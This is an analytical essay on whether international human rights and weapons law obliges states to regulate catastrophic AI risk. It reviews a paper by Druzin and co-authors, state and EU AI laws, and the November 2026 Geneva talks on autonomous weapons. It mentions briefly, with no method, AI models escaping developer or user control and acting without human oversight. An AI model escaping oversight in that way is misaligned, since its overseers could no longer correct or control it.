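3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create.
4. When a threat is grave but uncertain, precaution is part of that duty.
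5. States must therefore regulate AI.

Their case for the first step is about AI that escapes human control, not people who use AI as a weapon. The legal steps could apply to either danger, but each is open to challenge.

### Whether precaution is binding law

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Small island states had already argued for precaution during the climate negotiations, when their spokesman said they couldn't wait for conclusive proof of global warming because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

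The Rio Declaration isn't a treaty. To bind every state, precaution would have to be either a general principle of law or customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do because they think the law requires it. Druzin and his co-authors point to the many environmental treaties that include precaution, and agreements on chemicals, food safety and genetically modified organisms. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend" towards making precaution customary law.

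A trend towards recognising precaution does not yet make it a rule of international law, and other authorities are more doubtful. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. Druzin and his co-authors cite one scholar who thinks it applies only to the environment. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules, which helps only when there is already a rule to interpret.

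Druzin and his co-authors reply that the precautionary principle was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. That is a good reason to extend the principle to AI, but it doesn't show that states have agreed to do so.

Even lawyers who accept the principle disagree about its effect. Suppose a government wants to stop a company from publishing a model that is very good at virology, but can't prove that anyone would use it to make a weapon. Precaution might mean any of these things:

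- The government may restrict the model despite the gaps in the evidence.
- The government must do something about the risk.
- The company must prove that the model is safe before releasing it.

Precaution has the firmest legal support as a permission to act. WTO judges have accepted that a government protecting public health may rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists. The argument needs a duty to act, which has some support in the law of the sea and from European courts. The strictest version of precaution shifts the burden of proof, a reading the ICJ declined to adopt in its 2010 ruling on a pulp mill dispute. Druzin and his co-authors concede that this version lacks enough international support, yet still recommend keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential harms. No developer of a general-purpose model could meet that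 standard, because nobody can test everything that millions of users might try.

### How much evidence triggers a duty

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether police should have protected a family from a teacher obsessed with one of his pupils. The court held that the police have a duty to act when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. An attack by an unknown terrorist on unknown victims several years from now would not meet that test.

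Druzin and his co-authors therefore rely on cases about dangers to the public. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the committee considered a danger from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away.

But most of the committee found that Australia had not violated the islanders' right to life, partly because it still had time to protect them. (Australia lost on other grounds, including the islanders' right to enjoy their culture.) The case shows that a distant threat can come within the right to life, but that a government may not yet have broken its duty if it still has time to act.

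The European cases also involved more definite dangers. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people living nearby, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities of exactly that risk. The court didn't have to rely on precaution to find that the authorities should have acted. Nobody has a comparable report on an AI-designed virus that could kill everyone.

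The evidence of expert concern is also weaker than the paper implies. Druzin and his co-authors write that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher. The two findings come from different surveys, and the first covered only whether researchers found such a catastrophe plausible.

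In a case about weaponised AI, a court could avoid the argument about extinction. The right to life protects each individual, so a credible threat to a thousand people is enough to create a duty. Anthropic's own judgement that an unprotected Mythos 5 could help an expert team develop a new biological weapon is much better evidence of such a threat than any forecast of extinction. The risk of extinction would then affect only how much the state must do.

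Critics also object that precaution can rule out every option. Delaying AI might delay a medicine that saves millions of lives, and UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection famous, but Druzin and his co-authors point out that he makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he supports a large margin of safety, which regulators should achieve as cheaply as they can. This approach works well for screening DNA orders, which costs little and delays few medicines. It is harder to apply to a ban on developing more capable models, because a ban could lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

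### What states would have to do

The European court has described the duty in most detail for dangerous industries. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of these industries, and must make those responsible take practical steps to protect the public. States may choose how to do this. Druzin and his co-authors add duties to keep assessing the risk, cooperate with other governments and prosecute people responsible for deadly attacks. They also argue that a state is responsible if a threat from its territory harms people abroad.

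They deliberately leave open what form AI regulation should take. One government could license developers, another could merely require them to publish safety plans, and both might claim to have complied with the duty. The duty would therefore be most useful against a government that did nothing.

Human rights law is also difficult to enforce against the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based. The United States has ratified the UN treaty on civil and political rights but doesn't let individuals bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Druzin and his co-authors note that the right to life is also customary law, which binds both countries, but someone who wanted to sue would still have to find a court with jurisdiction over them. Human rights law doesn't bind companies directly, so a claimant would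 normally have to argue that a state had failed to control them.

### What weapons law already covers

Much of the law on weapons of mass destruction applies to AI without mentioning it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or keeping biological agents that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers viruses designed by AI as well as natural ones. States must also prevent anyone on their territory, including terrorists, from making such weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including new chemicals that aren't on its lists.

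Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a state could break it with little risk of detection. Both treaties also apply mainly to weapons and the people who make them. A company that trains a model to help doctors understand viruses hasn't developed a biological weapon, even if somebody else could use the model to make one. Each state has to decide for itself which safeguards the company needs.

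Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. An army buying an autonomous drone would have to examine whether the drone can tell soldiers from civilians. But the review concerns lawful use in battle, not the chance that the drone starts a nuclear war. Software that advises a president may not count as a weapon. States don't have to publish their reviews. The United States isn't a party to the protocol and carries out reviews under its own policy.

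A ban on all biological weapons covers any that might kill everyone, so these rules don't need to measure the risk of extinction, and they were never intended to.

### The question the World Court left open

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the court wrote that these weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet".

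Even so, the judges found no complete ban. They held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but they couldn't decide whether it would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote.

This is a serious problem for the argument that the possibility of extinction alone makes a technology illegal. The judges recognised the danger but still looked for a specific rule against the weapon. They also held that the right to life still applies in wartime, but that the laws of war determine which killings violate it. A government could therefore argue that the laws of war, rather than a general duty of precaution, should govern its use of military AI.

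It is an open question whether a desperate state may legally launch nuclear weapons, so nobody can say for certain that AI software in nuclear command would be illegal if it helped such a state to do so. There is no such doubt about biological weapons, which the 1972 convention bans in all circumstances.

The Human Rights Committee has since gone further, declaring in its general comment on the right to life that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with that right. It said that states must keep such weapons from terrorists, and it opposed using autonomous weapons unless states can show that such use respects the right to life. The committee's comments carry weight but don't bind states. They provide a more direct argument about weaponised AI than Druzin and his co-authors' analogy with pollution.

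The 1996 opinion also shows how little a duty to negotiate may achieve. The judges all agreed that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude the negotiations. Thirty years later, more than 12,000 warheads remain. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued three nuclear powers over this duty, but in 2016 the court dismissed the cases without deciding whether those states had breached it.

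### Catastrophe as a legal category

Legislators have found a way to regulate catastrophic AI risks without deciding whether extinction is possible. They pick a much smaller disaster, name some ways AI could cause it, and require developers to explain how they will prevent it. California led the way among American states with SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with the RAISE Act and SB 315. The EU's AI Act uses the broader idea of "systemic risk". New York amended its law in 2026 to match California's more closely:

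| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{25}$ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Any provider of a model with systemic risk |
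| Harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same | Significant effects on the EU market, including harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread widely |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

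In California, the harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore puts misuse and loss of control in one legal category. It also excludes information that people could already get in similar form elsewhere, which reflects the idea of uplift.

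If an attack killed all eight billion people, the death toll would be 160 million times California's threshold. The low threshold has a practical advantage, because evidence that a model could help kill 51 people is far easier to find than evidence that it could kill everyone. But a developer has the same basic duties whether the worst disaster its model could plausibly cause would kill 51 people or five billion.

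California mainly regulates what companies disclose and whether they keep their promises. A large developer has to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. It can break the law by ignoring its plan, and a court can check whether it did, but faithfully following a weak plan may be legal. New York's legislators originally went further, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amendments replaced the ban with rules like California's.

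The EU's definition of systemic risk has no minimum death toll, which makes it more flexible but less predictable. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, makes it more specific by naming four such risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU can also require developers to reduce these risks, not just describe how they plan to. However, the AI Act exempts purely military systems.

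All these laws concentrate on general-purpose models. A specialised tool that only designs viruses or proteins would usually fall outside them, though it could be dangerous with far less computing power. President Biden's 2023 order on AI partly covered this gap. It set a reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. Druzin and his co-authors describe Biden's order as limited to matters such as fraud, cybersecurity and jobs, but it also dealt with biological and nuclear weapons.

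They are right that none of these laws explicitly addresses extinction. But their complaint that regulators deal only with separate, smaller risks is less convincing for weaponised AI, because a safeguard against a smaller attack may also prevent a larger one.

### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

International rules have advanced more slowly than national ones. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention dates from 1980 and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate agreements called protocols. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, although its members have discussed them for more than a decade.

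Support for negotiations looked overwhelming. In October, 163 states had backed them in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A group of government experts had spent several years drafting possible rules. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 countries considered the draft rules a good enough basis for negotiations.

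However, the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would have about a 28% chance of passing. Real objections aren't independent or random, but the calculation shows how much harder it is to satisfy everyone than to win a vote.

Russia used this power on the first day, when it refused to approve the agenda unless observers, including campaign groups, spoke only at the end of the session (IBTimes UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). No other state supported the demand. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened. A proposal for a binding protocol became one for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states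 to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty, but other reports agree about the result.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate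 to negotiate one.

Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) attributes the deadlock mainly to their dislike of binding rules. The American government preferred to spend five years drafting voluntary guidelines. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates thought humanitarian law was already sufficient, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises a Guardian report. States that already have the technology have an obvious reason to avoid limits on its use.

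Reports conflict about some other countries' positions. RBC-Ukraine lists France and Germany among the opponents of a binding treaty, but IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, includes them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one. RBC-Ukraine also reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately wasting time but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. This account is more favourable to the United States than Løvold's.

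Armies already have to distinguish civilians from soldiers whatever weapon they use, so the argument that existing law is enough is partly right. But that rule doesn't specify how much control a person must have over a machine that chooses its own targets. An earlier draft required people to verify such targets, but American and Russian delegates removed that requirement in September, according to RBC-Ukraine. They would have had less reason to remove it if the obligation were already clear.

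The majority could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. No single country could then veto it, but the countries with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it because they fear an invasion. A treaty without the major powers could still make autonomous weapons less acceptable and harder to sell, but it would do little to slow a drone battle between two powers that hadn't signed.

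The Geneva talks were about protecting civilians and keeping people in control of force, not about preventing extinction. Even a strong treaty would not cover biological weapons or most uses of AI in nuclear command. Drones are unlikely to kill everyone, whether or not swarms count as weapons of mass destruction. The treaty would help prevent a global catastrophe mainly by making accidental escalation less likely.

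### The lawyers behind the agenda

The effort to make the law address extinction risk comes largely from a small professional community. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, describes his *Existential Advocacy* (2024) as the first empirical study of the community's legal wing. He interviewed 53 people and spent time inside the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation. The wider movement grew out of academic work at Oxford and has founded dozens of non-profit groups. Most of its members see AI as the greatest danger. The threats Bliss describes include weaponised AI and AI that escapes human control.

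Lawyers who campaign for social change often begin with a group of people who have suffered an injustice. The lawyers Bliss studied instead use what he calls a "priorities methodology", in which they systematically compare possible goals and strategies, try to correct for their own biases, and pick the ones they expect to do the most good. This can direct attention to a disaster that has no victims yet, but it depends heavily on guesses about probability. Bliss cites Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and he warns that such figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

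Critics accuse the movement of drawing attention away from people suffering injustice now. One of Bliss's interviewees said lawmakers often raise a more practical objection, that there are many "crocodiles closer to the boat". Bliss also finds that the careful, formal way these lawyers set priorities creates tension when they try to build a larger movement, since other lawyers and campaigners may have priorities of their own.

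He also raises a problem of accountability. Members of a tenants' group can tell their lawyer what they want and dismiss a lawyer who ignores them, but future generations can do neither. Two lawyers could claim to represent the same unborn people, with one demanding a ban on advanced AI and the other faster medical research.

Lawyers concerned with weaponised AI can avoid much of this difficulty. Everyone who would die in an attack next year is already alive, and can vote, complain or sue. A lawyer who wants better controls on synthetic DNA can act for them without claiming to know what people will want in a thousand years.
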